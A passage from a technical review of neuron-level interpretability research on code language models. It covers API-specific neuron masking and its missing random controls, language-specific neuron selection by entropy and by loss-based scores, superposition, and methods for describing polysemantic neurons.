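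A neuron's top contexts tend to resemble each other, so the real lists are not random. Matches cluster in some lists and are absent from others, which lowers the number of lists with at least one match. The filter hides this clustering because it treats a list with one match the same as a list with fifty.

The number of matches is far more informative. With *p* at 0.85 per cent, chance alone would produce the following:

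| Matches required among 50 contexts | Neurons expected by chance |
|---|---|
| at least 1 | 114,020 |
| at least 2 | about 22,000 |
| at least 3 | about 2,900 |
| at least 5 | about 23 |

If a neuron has 40 matches that aren't copies of one line, they can't be due to chance. Even if a tenth of all contexts contained `np.`, fewer than one random list in 10³⁰ would have that many. The researchers already had these counts, which they used to sort the neurons into ranges, so they could have required at least five or ten matches with no extra work.

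### Switching the neurons off

The masking experiment used the lenient rule. For each API, Haider and colleagues zeroed the input weights of every neuron with a match among its top contexts. They then tested the model on 10,000 lines that used the API and 10,000 that didn't.

For Python and Go, the test was whether the model predicted the right token immediately after the API's name. Given `val = np.`, for example, the correct answer might be `array`. For Java they chose two common methods and tested whether the model produced the method's name at the right place. Accuracies are percentages:

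| Model and language | API or method | On the API: before | On the API: masked | Other code: before | Other code: masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, Python | `np.` | 61.06 | 41.07 | 61.53 | 58.10 |
| CodeGen, Python | `torch.` | 59.32 | 48.36 | 61.74 | 60.70 |
| PolyCoder, Python | `np.` | 55.19 | 41.26 | 80.18 | 76.18 |
| PolyCoder, Python | `torch.` | 54.61 | 34.77 | 79.92 | 77.38 |
| PolyCoder, Go | `log.` | 69.23 | 62.13 | 71.52 | 70.60 |
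| PolyCoder, Go | `time.` | 67.23 | 35.42 | 71.52 | 64.56 |
| PolyCoder, Java | `.equals(` | 75.59 | 63.09 | 79.91 | 77.87 |
| PolyCoder, Java | `.get(` | 47.67 | 23.52 | 79.77 | 68.87 |

For PolyCoder and `torch.`, the paper reports a fall of 4.0 points on other code, but its own figures give 2.54. The row above correctly lists a fall of 4.0, so the 4.0 here is probably a copying error.

In all eight cases, accuracy fell more on the API than on other code. With samples of this size, falls of 7 points or more are very unlikely to be noise. The model lost almost half of its correct predictions for `time.` and slightly more than half for `.get(`.

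The claim that masking does little harm to predictions on other code holds for `log.` and for `torch.` on CodeGen, where the loss was about one point. It is hard to accept for `.get(`, where the share of wrong predictions on other code rose from 20.2 to 31.1 per cent, an increase a programmer would notice.

Haider and colleagues don't report how many neurons they masked, and this affects what the result means. If they applied the rule as they state it, they switched off 114,020 neurons for `np.` on CodeGen, a third of the total. It would then be surprising that the score on other code fell by only 3.43 points, and odd to call the knowledge localised. But they also write that they deactivated a small percentage of neurons, which suggests they used another threshold that the paper doesn't describe.

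The researchers' account of polysemantic neurons is similarly puzzling. They write that they did not mask these neurons, and give this as one reason why accuracy on the API did not fall to zero. But a text search can't recognise a polysemantic neuron, and nobody had read more than a small fraction of the 114,020 neurons. All three polysemantic neurons they print have a context containing `np.`, or at least `array_frombytes` beside one that does, so the stated rule would have masked all three.

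The test lines also came from the same files as the top contexts, so some neurons may have been on the list because they responded strongly to the lines the researchers then tested. Lines from repositories outside the search would have been a fairer test.

### The control that is missing

Even if masking damaged everything the model does equally, accuracy could fall further on `np.` than on other code, because some predictions are more fragile. After `np.` the model has to choose among hundreds of functions, and a small disturbance may change its choice. Ordinary code is full of closing brackets and repeated variable names, which a damaged model can probably still predict. So the accuracy on other code doesn't show how much of the fall on `np.` is due to the specific neurons the researchers chose.

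Masking the same number of random neurons would show whether the drop depends on which neurons are masked. If accuracy after `np.` also fell by about 20 points, the neurons the filter selected would matter no more to that accuracy than random ones. If it fell by 3 points, most of the original drop would have to come from the choice of neurons.

Fragile predictions are a problem in practice. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) switched off 126 random units in Qwen3-8B, a text model, as a control for a different experiment. Accuracy fell from 94.2 to 63.8 per cent on a mathematics test, stayed at about 82 per cent on a general knowledge test, and fell by less than two points on programming problems. Someone who didn't know the units had been chosen at random might have called them mathematics neurons.

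A good control can also support the original claim. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) switched off 5,228 neurons that seemed important for grammar, 1.1 per cent of the model's total, and this changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word in 41.2 per cent of cases. Switching off the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it in only 3.6 per cent. The experiment on `np.` would be far more persuasive with such a comparison. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* later checked neurons tied to a programming language by also ablating an equal number of random neurons.

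A random set of the same number of neurons isn't always an adequate control. Ji and colleagues found that a model depends on a tiny set of units that are consistently active on every kind of prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 90 of these units reduced accuracy to zero on all four tests used, including the one for code, while switching off 90 random units made little difference. (The researchers count units in the attention blocks as well as feed-forward neurons.) If an API's list happened to include a few such units, masking it would do far more damage than masking a random set of the same size, for reasons unrelated to the API. This matters more for short lists than for one that covers a third of the network, since a random third would also contain many of those units.

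The control should therefore also match how active the neurons normally are, or how far masking moves them from their usual values. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a control for neurons tied to a human language. It picks the same number of random neurons from the same layers and shifts each one by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the random neurons had about 1 per cent of the effect of shifting the language neurons, averaged over three random draws.

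Haider and colleagues could also have used their existing lists to mask the `torch.` neurons and test the model on `np.`, and then the reverse. If masking each list mainly hurt predictions for its own library, fragility could not be the explanation, because masking the other list would leave those same predictions mostly intact. The two lists would overlap, since many files use both libraries, so it would be best to leave out the neurons that appear in both.

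### Activation ranges instead of whole neurons

A year later, Haider and other colleagues argued in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) that assigning a whole neuron to one concept is a mistake, even if the neuron is highly active for that concept. They published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

The follow-up studies four text models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, and does not revisit the code experiments. Its inputs have known labels, such as news stories labelled as sport, business, technology or world affairs. Its "neurons" are the numbers in a layer's output vector, mostly at the second-to-last layer, rather than feed-forward neurons. It does not cite the 2024 paper.

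For each label, the researchers ranked the neurons by their average activation, ignoring the sign, and compared the top 30 per cent across labels. For positive and negative film reviews in GPT-2, the top groups overlapped by more than 60 per cent, whereas independent groups would overlap by about 30 per cent. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that important neurons are polysemantic. The overlap may partly result from the ranking method, since a neuron whose activation is always large will rank high for every label without distinguishing between them.

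They instead treat each concept as occupying a range of a neuron's activations. For a concept *c*, they calculate the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the neuron's activation over inputs labelled *c*. They then set the activation to zero only when it falls between *μ* − 2.5*σ* and *μ* + 2.5*σ*.

Range masking worked rather well on news stories in GPT-2 when half of the neurons were affected. Accuracy on the target topic fell by about 85 points, compared with 87 for ordinary masking, while accuracy on the other topics fell by 6 points rather than 16. The benefit was smaller in Llama, where accuracy on the other topics fell by 48 points with range masking and 66 with ordinary masking. The ranges of different topics often overlap heavily in Llama. The overlap was more than three quarters in 28 per cent of comparisons on the news stories.

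A neuron in Llama seemed to respond to technology news. Stories near the middle of its activation range for that topic were about processors and chips, but those near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet. A reader who saw only the top-activating stories might have described it as a business neuron. However, the language model that identified these themes had information about which part of the range each story came from, so its judgement was not independent.

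The follow-up offers a plausible reason why masking hurt other code in the 2024 results, which is that the neurons on an API's list also had other functions. Range masking on CodeGen-Mono might test this, but the method would need changes first. It assumes that a neuron's activations for one concept form a roughly symmetrical bell curve, as they did in the text models. But feed-forward neurons are often near zero on most inputs and high on a few. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 0 on 80 per cent of the lines with `np.` and 5 on the rest. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2, so the range runs from −4 to 6. That range covers all of the neuron's activations on those lines, so range masking would have the same effect as switching the whole neuron off.

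## Neurons tied to one programming language (2023–2025)

A list of top contexts drawn only from Java files, like those Haider and colleagues made for PolyCoder, can't show that a neuron is specific to Java. A corpus of several languages only partly solves this problem. For example, a neuron might fire on 60 per cent of the tokens in each of four languages, with activations that reach 9 in Java but only 7 in the others. Its top 50 contexts could then all be Java.

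To call a neuron a Java neuron, a researcher needs to know how it responds to code outside its top-activating contexts. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers investigated this in three ways: training classifiers on single neurons, comparing firing rates, and estimating each neuron's effect on the model's loss in each language.

### A classifier with one neuron

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from labelled files and looked for neurons whose activations could predict the label. They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that use the activations of at most *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, they looked for the single neuron that best separates, say, Go from everything else. They studied seven Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on a mixture of text and code.

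The researchers took 5,397 512-token stretches from GitHub files in nine languages and averaged each neuron's activation over each stretch. They left out the first 50 tokens to avoid licence notices. The probes were least accurate on HTML and XML, probably because those files contain a lot of plain text.

An average over 512 tokens doesn't show which tokens the neuron responds to, so for the most promising neurons, the researchers recorded the activation at every token and compared the same token across languages. Neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model fires on `return` in Go code but not in other languages. The token is the same in every language, so the neuron must be responding to something in the code before it. A list of top contexts might well have shown the Go `return` statements, but not that the neuron doesn't fire on `return` in Java.

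Setting this neuron to zero made the model's predictions worse on Go and left other languages nearly unaffected. But the effect of a single neuron shrinks quickly as models get larger. Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating a neuron that responds to French raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model and by 0.2 per cent in the largest. In a model as large as CodeGen-Mono, ablating a single genuine Go neuron might make little difference.

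### The entropy of firing rates

A probe needs a new classifier for each language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, proposed a score that covers all the languages at once, which they called language activation probability entropy. They designed it for human languages, but the calculation works for any set of labelled corpora:

1. For each language *k*, measure the firing rate *pₖ*, the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero.
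2. Divide each rate by the sum of the rates, so that the results add up to 1: *qₖ* = *pₖ* / Σ*pⱼ*.
3. Compute the entropy of these shares, which is low if one language dominates:

$$H=-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k.$$

4. Keep the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that rarely fire in any language.

Take a neuron that fires on 40 per cent of Java tokens and on 2 per cent of tokens in Python, Go and C++. The rates add up to 46 per cent, so the shares are 0.870 for Java and 0.043 for each of the others. The entropy is

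$$-0.870\ln 0.870-3\times 0.043\ln 0.043\approx 0.12+0.41=0.53$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Equal rates in all four languages would give ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which is the maximum. A neuron that fired only in Java would score 0.

Dividing by the sum discards how often the neuron fires overall. Rates of 4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 per cent also give an entropy of 0.53 nats, which is why the last step needs a minimum firing rate. Tang and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of all firing rates, which was 51.5 per cent in their largest model. The neuron in the example fires on only 40 per cent of Java tokens, so it would fall below that minimum.

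The name "language-specific" can also mislead. A neuron counts as specific to every language in which its firing rate exceeds the minimum, so it can be "specific" to several at once, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out. For example, among twelve languages, a neuron that fires equally in Java and C# and nowhere else has an entropy of 0.69 nats, far below the maximum of 2.48.

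The choice of languages matters just as much. A neuron with rates of 60 per cent in Java and 3 per cent in each of Python, Go and C++ scores 0.53. Adding C# to the comparison, if the neuron also fires on 60 per cent of it, raises the same neuron's score to 0.97.

The method worked well on human languages. Switching off the neurons for one language mostly damaged the model's performance in that language, while a variant based on average activations instead of firing rates did more damage to other languages. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, which the researchers attribute to shared characters. Programming languages share far more of their vocabulary than Chinese and Japanese do, so it wasn't obvious that the method would work on them.

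### Eleven languages in two Llama models

In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), Kargaran, Liu and colleagues applied the entropy measure to CodeLlama 7B, a code model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a general one. They used up to 50,000 GitHub files for each of 11 languages (C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust) and the same number of English Wikipedia articles. To be selected, a neuron had to fire on more than 53 per cent of tokens in at least one language in CodeLlama, or 55 per cent in Llama 3.1.

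They then switched off each language's neurons and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Switching off about 400 neurons per language raised perplexity mainly for the intended language and hardly affected the others. In Llama 3.1, switching off more neurons widened this gap for most languages, but much less for Java, C#, C++ and HTML.

Kargaran and colleagues attribute the failure for Java and C# to their similarity to other languages. Using 581 code snippets that exist in seven languages, they measured how often the model's internal representation of a snippet was closer to that of its translation than to that of any other snippet. Java and C# had the highest scores in Llama 3.1. If the model represents Java much as it represents C# and C++, few neurons will be specific to Java.

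I think the selection rule may have added to the problem. The researchers selected the same number of neurons for every language to make the comparison easier. If Java has few neurons of its own, its list must include neurons that also serve other languages, and switching those off will impair the model in those languages too.

CodeLlama gave even weaker results. The changes in perplexity were small, and when more than 12,500 neurons were turned off, other languages sometimes suffered more than the intended one. Removing a language's neurons clearly hurt that language most only in the case of English. The researchers hypothesise that CodeLlama may share neurons among programming languages because it began with the weights of Llama 2 and then trained mainly on code, but two models are too few to test this.

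The location of the neurons depended on how strictly "specific" was defined. Both models have 32 layers, numbered here from 0. Most of the selected neurons were in layers 0 to 4, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons selected for only one programming language were mostly in layers 29 to 31. A plausible reason is that the last layers determine the next token, which has to match the spelling and punctuation of one particular language. Llama 3.1 had more of these exclusive neurons near the output than CodeLlama, which fits its better ablation results.

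### Scoring neurons by their effect on the loss

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, posted in December 2025, argues that the entropy measure shouldn't be applied to code unchanged. Programming languages share operators, variable names and constructs such as `for` and `while`, which can distort the firing rates. The study tested the measure on Llama-3.1-8B with five languages, and it performed poorly. Switching off the neurons selected for Python lowered the share of Python problems solved from 46.3 to 42.8 per cent, but the share of JavaScript problems solved fell further, from 40.9 to 26.0 per cent. Switching off the Java neurons slightly raised the Java score.

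The objection is only partly convincing, because a neuron that fires on `for` equally often in every language does seem language-agnostic. The better argument is that firing doesn't show whether a neuron affects the model's prediction. A neuron could fire in every language but affect the prediction only in Go.

The study's own score takes this into account. For neuron *n* and language *L*, it averages over code samples *s*:

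$$S(n,L)=\mathbb{E}_{s\in L}\left[\,|a_n(s)|\cdot\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(s)}{\partial a_n(s)}\right|\,\right].$$

Here *aₙ(s)* is the activation and 𝓛*(s)* is the model's loss on the sample. The derivative measures how quickly the loss changes with small changes in the activation. Multiplying it by the activation gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the activation went to zero. The arbitrary scale of a neuron's activations doesn't affect the product, because the derivative shrinks by the same factor as the activations grow.

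A neuron passes if its score exceeds a minimum in at least one language and its highest score is at least 1.5 times its second highest. The researchers then rank these neurons by their highest score and keep the top 1 per cent. They count about 1.5 million "neurons" in Llama-3.1-8B, more than three times the number in its feed-forward layers, because they include units in the attention blocks.

The test was HumanEval-X, a set of programming problems with versions in several languages. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved in at least one of three attempts, always in the language whose neurons were switched off:

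| Language | Units chosen by the new score | Intact model | Those units off | Same number of random units off | Entropy-selected neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 45.9 |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 | 51.5 |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 | 42.8 |
| Go | 315 | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 | 33.9 |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 | 47.1 |

Go is the clearest case. Switching off 315 units almost eliminated the model's ability to write working Go, while its Java score didn't change and its Python score fell by less than two points. The entropy measure had selected four times as many neurons for Go, but removing them lowered the score by less than one point. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger code model, removing the Go units reduced the score from 71.3 to 4.3 per cent, while removing random units reduced it to 58.0 per cent.

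These comparisons include a random control, which Haider and colleagues lacked when they masked neurons for individual APIs. But the control isn't very stable. Switching off 2,290 random units lowered the JavaScript score to 25.0 per cent, whereas switching off 4,656 lowered it only to 37.2 per cent. The smaller set may have contained a few units that the whole model depends on, like those Ji and colleagues found. Averaging over several random sets would give a better baseline, although the effect for Go is too large for this to matter much.

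The score was also likely to do well on this test, since it picks units by their estimated effect on the loss and the test then removes them. Solving programming problems is a strict measure, because one wrong token can stop a program from compiling, and Go's compiler rejects even an unused variable. A fall to 4 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost nearly everything it knew about Go. A small, frequent error would only slightly change perplexity, the measure Kargaran and colleagues used.

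Removing the units tied to one language sometimes lowered scores in others. In Llama, removing the C++ units lowered the Java score from 49.4 to 31.7 per cent, and removing the Python units lowered the JavaScript score from 40.9 to 9.2 per cent. The study relates this to similarities between languages, such as the C-style syntax of Java and C++. In Qwen, however, removing the Python units barely affected JavaScript. Qwen solved 98 per cent of the JavaScript problems before the removal, so that test may have been too easy to reveal moderate damage.

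The study seems to succeed with Java where Kargaran and colleagues failed. Removing its Java units from Llama lowered the model's score by 22 points in Java and by less than 5 in any other language tested. But the five languages didn't include C#. Some of the 1,008 units may matter just as much for C#, in which case they would have failed the 1.5 rule if C# had been included.

### Middle layers shared across languages

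*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* also looked for layers that represent what a program does regardless of the language. For each layer, it compared the average representation of a function with those of a copy with renamed variables and a solution to the same problem in another language. Similarity was high in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and 31 to 43 of Qwen.

A separate classifier predicted each token's parser-assigned grammatical role from its representation. Its accuracy was high in the early layers, lowest around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and higher again near the output. The study calls the middle ranges "concept layers" because equivalent programs have similar representations there and grammatical roles are hard to recover.

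High similarity can be misleading if a layer represents all programs similarly. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the average similarity of programs that solve different problems. The concept-layer study partly addresses the problem by using the representations to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing, which requires telling different programs apart. The best layers for this task fell within the proposed ranges. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama's layer 9 scored 0.82, compared with 0.68 when the researchers asked the model directly.

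The account fits the neuron counts in Llama 3.1 quite well. Most of the neurons that Kargaran and colleagues selected lie below layer 5 or in layers 18 to 22, on either side of the proposed concept layers. The similarity measurements used whole layers, so they do not show that each neuron in layers 8 to 15 represents a concept.

### Shared keywords and syntax

A neuron can look like a Go neuron because it responds to the word `func`, which introduces a function in Go. Python and Java have no such keyword, so the neuron would fire mostly on Go code and have low entropy. One check is to run Python code such as `func = make_handler()` through the model. If the neuron fires there, "the word `func`" is a better description than "Go code".

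*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses the entropy measure, argues for a similar pattern in human languages: text models represent a language's writing system more than its grammar. In code, keywords and punctuation play much the same role as a writing system, though they are not an exact equivalent.

Shared spelling can also make a model seem to treat two languages more alike than it does. *What, Where, and How* (2026) measured whether a DeepSeek and a Qwen code model use the same neurons for equivalent constructs in Python and Rust. It tested seven pairs, covering loops, branches, loop control, function definitions, imports, `return` and type definitions. DeepSeek shared neurons for all seven, and Qwen for all but function definitions, which begin with `def` in Python and `fn` in Rust.

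The study attributes that failure to the difference in surface form. This can't be the whole explanation, because Python and Rust also use different words for imports (`import` and `use`) and for defining types (`class` and `struct`), and Qwen passed on both. The words `for`, `if`, `break` and `return` are the same in both languages, so shared neurons for those constructs are weak evidence of a shared concept, much weaker than neurons shared between `import` and `use`.

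Gurnee's comparison of `return` across languages controls for spelling and would be easy to extend. A researcher could compute separate firing rates for every token that two languages share, such as `return`, `if` and `(`, and calculate the entropy from those alone. A neuron that still fires more often in Go must be responding to the surrounding code. This would miss neurons that respond to Go's own keywords, but those are easier to describe from their top contexts.

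### What firing rates and top contexts each miss

Consider three invented neurons and a corpus with equal amounts of Java, Python, Go and C++. The peak is the highest activation in each language:

| Neuron | Fires in Java | Fires in each other language | Java peak | Peak elsewhere | Entropy | Top 50 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 9 | 7 | 1.39 | could all be Java |
| B | 60% | 3% | 9 | 9 | 0.53 | about 43 Java |
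| C | 0.5% | 0% | 9 | none | 0 | all Java |

Neuron C fires only on `@Override`, a marker that Java programmers put before certain methods. It is the most specific to Java of the three neurons, yet the entropy measure would exclude it because it fires too rarely. A reader could identify it immediately from its top contexts, but would be more likely to misjudge neuron A that way, which the entropy measure correctly classifies as active in every language. I assume neuron B's activations are equally strong in all four languages, so its list of top contexts would look less purely Java than A's.

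Firing rates also leave out how strongly a neuron activates. Neuron A could fire equally often in every language but have activations usually near 8 in Java and near 3 elsewhere. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* therefore compares a neuron's full activation distributions in each pair of languages by measuring the area that the two curves share. If the overlap is near 0, the neuron's activation alone is usually enough to identify which of the two languages the input is in. An ablation is still needed to find out how the larger activations affect the model's predictions, and so whether A is a Java neuron in any useful sense.

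Firing rates and the loss-based score don't show what a selected neuron responds to. A neuron with low entropy whose top language is Java might respond to Java's type declarations, to long documentation comments, or to the licence notice of one large Java project. Reading its top-activating contexts can distinguish these possibilities. Gurnee and colleagues found, for example, that many of their code neurons become inactive inside comments, so "Java code" may be a more accurate label for a neuron than "Java file".

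Top contexts are an especially poor sample for this purpose, though, because the neurons Kargaran and colleagues selected are active on more than half of all tokens in at least one language. A random sample of the contexts where these neurons are active would be more informative.

A neuron's highest activations in languages where it isn't supposed to fire are more useful than those in the language it seems tied to. Gurnee and colleagues recommend checking them because an average firing rate can easily hide a rare second trigger. For a supposed Java neuron, the contexts to read first are its top 50 in Python, Go and C++, along with their activation values. If they include C++ class definitions with activations as high as those in Java, the neuron probably responds to a kind of syntax that Java happens to use more often.

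## Neurons that respond to several unrelated patterns (2022–2026)

A neuron that appears to respond to Java may also respond to an unrelated pattern in C++. Such neurons are common, and the leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this line slices an array". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) define it roughly as a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and they acknowledge that this definition is slightly circular. They showed that small networks store features in superposition. If code models do the same, many of their neurons have no single correct description.

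### Three features in two neurons

Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, with activations *a* and *b*, and has to record three features of a line of code:

| Feature of the line | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| array slice | 1 | 0 |
| network connection | 0 | 1 |
| test assertion | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can recover all three from the two numbers:

$$\text{slice}=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\quad \text{connection}=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\quad \text{assertion}=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

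On a line with only a test assertion, *a* and *b* are both 1, and the formulas correctly give 0, 0 and 1. They are also correct on a line with only a slice or only a network connection. They fail on `sock.send(data[:1024])`, which contains both a slice and a network connection, because *a* and *b* are again both 1 and the formulas give the same result as for a test assertion.

That error matters more when the features coincide often. If slices and connections each occur independently in 1 per cent of lines, they occur together in one line in 10,000, so the error is rare enough to accept in exchange for a third feature. If each occurs in 30 per cent of lines, the error affects 9 lines in 100.

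Both neurons are polysemantic here, and more training wouldn't fix that, because two neurons can't give three features one neuron each.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features *x* into fewer numbers and then rebuild it as

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b),$$

where *W* is a table of weights and *b* is now a list of constants. With five features and room for two numbers, the result depended on how often each feature was absent. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

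Features must overlap once they outnumber the dimensions, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains for the same toy model. In a large layer the overlaps can be slight, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer of 10,240 neurons could in principle hold far more than 10,240 features with little interference.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Polysemantic neurons alone are not enough to show superposition, because a layer with enough neurons for all its features could still store each feature as a mixture of several neurons. Some rotation of the axes would then give every feature its own axis, which is impossible under superposition.

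### Why the strongest pattern fills the list

In practice, one pattern will usually activate a neuron more strongly than another, whereas the example gave neuron *a* the same activation on slices and assertions. Suppose instead that neuron *a*'s activations average 8 on slices and 5 on test assertions, that both sets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the corpus contains 1,000 of each pattern.

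The fiftieth-highest slice then has an activation of about 9.6. The chance that a given assertion exceeds this is about two in a million, so the top 50 contexts are all slices. Keeping the top 200 wouldn't help, because the first assertion would appear at around rank 465.

Making assertions more common has little effect on how many appear in the top 50. With 100,000 of them in the corpus, the expected number is still only about 0.2. A reader of the list would most likely not see one, even though assertions would account for 98 per cent of the neuron's total activation on the two patterns.

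### Several descriptions for one neuron

*NeuronScope* keeps the neuron as the unit and gives it a separate description for each pattern. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the neuron's top-activating texts and drafts broad descriptions, keeping every plausible cue.
2. GPT-4o splits the drafts into single conditions, for example that the neuron fires on the symbol `#`.
3. A program places conditions with similar meanings close together, groups the neighbours and keeps the most central condition in each group.
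4. GPT-4o rewrites each remaining description for up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round. A simulation score, the correlation between predicted and true activations, selects the best.

The study covered four layers in each of three text models, with top contexts from chat logs and web pages. The ranges below run across the four layers:

| Model | Patterns per neuron | Score without rewriting | Score with rewriting |
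|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting raised the score in every layer, by 0.05 to 0.10. But the paper scored only the full procedure and the same procedure without its last step, so the scores don't show whether several descriptions predict activations better than one. The paper makes that comparison by printing descriptions side by side, without scores. The pattern counts may not be typical of all neurons, because the study used the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often.

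Its code examples show what splitting can add and how it can go wrong. Neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, which received six descriptions, responds to the `#` of a Python comment and the `+` of an added line in a version-control diff, both mentioned earlier. A single description would probably have been "code symbols", which is much less informative.

The two patterns may be related. Both could be described as "a symbol at the start of a line that marks its type", since a diff's `+` always starts a line and a comment's `#` often does. This single description is better if the neuron does not activate on the `+` in `a + b` or on a `#` that follows code on the same line. Haider and colleagues had a similar problem with a CodeGen neuron whose three contexts looked unrelated but all converted data into an array.

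Another description of neuron 8893 mentions empty or oddly placed double braces, `{{}}`, which probably never appeared in the code. The drafts for a different neuron quote text such as `{{Select}}-Object` and `{{fields}}=objectAnnotations`, where the braces evidently mark the tokens on which the neuron fired. GPT-4o seems to have treated this highlighting as part of the pattern, and the error remained through all four steps. One draft also included a plausible pattern, that the neuron fires on words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions these words.

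The other neuron, number 6025 in the same layer, also seems to have been given more descriptions than it needs. It received separate ones for field access, keywords such as "Select" and "part", and function names with their parameters. But the examples quoted in the first draft are all code that selects which fields of some data to return, so a single description would cover them.

The strongest argument for splitting is that it makes each claim narrow enough to test. A parser can check "the start of a Python comment" over a million tokens, but "code symbols" is too vague for any program to check. The main limitation is that splitting can only describe patterns already in the list of top-activating contexts. If the list consists of 50 array slices, splitting it cannot produce a description of test assertions, even if the neuron also responds to them.

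### What the neuron does to the output

Geva and colleagues multiplied a neuron's output weights by the model's vocabulary table to see which words it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) used this to write descriptions. GPT-4o mini receives the 50 tokens that a unit promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most, and describes what they have in common. A second method runs 32 short random texts through the model, forces the unit's activation to a high value, and collects the 20 tokens whose scores rise most and the 20 whose scores fall most.

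A unit's top contexts and the words it promotes can concern quite different subjects. One unit in the study activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but promotes words about war. Together, the contexts and promoted words suggest that the unit helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have suggested alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each description two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't, and the description passed if the fitting sentences activated the unit more on average. In the output test, the model under study wrote one text with the unit forced high and two more, each with a different random unit forced high. A language model then had to pick which of the three texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the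 time.

Descriptions based on top contexts did better on the input test, while those based on the unit's output did better on the output test, by up to 15 to 30 points. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. Even the better methods reached only about 45 to 50 per cent on the output test for units in feed-forward layers, so a description was often a poor guide to the effect of forcing the unit's activation.

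The input test is lenient enough that "array slice" and "colon" would both pass it for the hypothetical neuron described earlier, since sentences of either kind activate it more than sentences with no colon. The neuron's output weights might show which description fits better. If it promotes digits and `]`, it helps to continue a slice, but if it promotes line breaks, it is more likely to be about the colons that open a block.

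Output weights are less useful for identifying which patterns activate a polysemantic neuron, because the neuron adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, whichever pattern is present. They can reveal a shared purpose behind contexts that look unrelated, such as an array slice and a dictionary lookup, which both need a closing bracket. But under superposition the output vector may itself mix several features, and then the promoted tokens will have no clear pattern.

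### Splitting the weights

Avrahamy and colleagues address that mixture with a method called ROTATE, which splits a neuron's weight vector into simpler vectors without running any text through the model. It relies on kurtosis, a measure of how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]-3.$$

Here *z* is the list of scores that a vector gives the tokens in the vocabulary, *μ* is their mean and *σ* their standard deviation. Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 0. If 10 tokens out of 10,000 share one high score and the rest score zero, the kurtosis is about 995.

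A vector that promotes a single concept should have high kurtosis, because it acts on few tokens. To check this, Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that earlier work had tied to one concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median one-concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B.

ROTATE starts from a weight vector *w* and searches for a vector *v* of the same length that minimises

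$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vE)\big)+1-\cos(v,w),$$

where *E* is the vocabulary table and *λ* sets the balance between the two aims. The first term pushes *v* towards a small set of tokens, and the remainder keeps it close to *w*. The program then masks the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, 50 times in all. Without the masking it kept finding nearly the same vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels.

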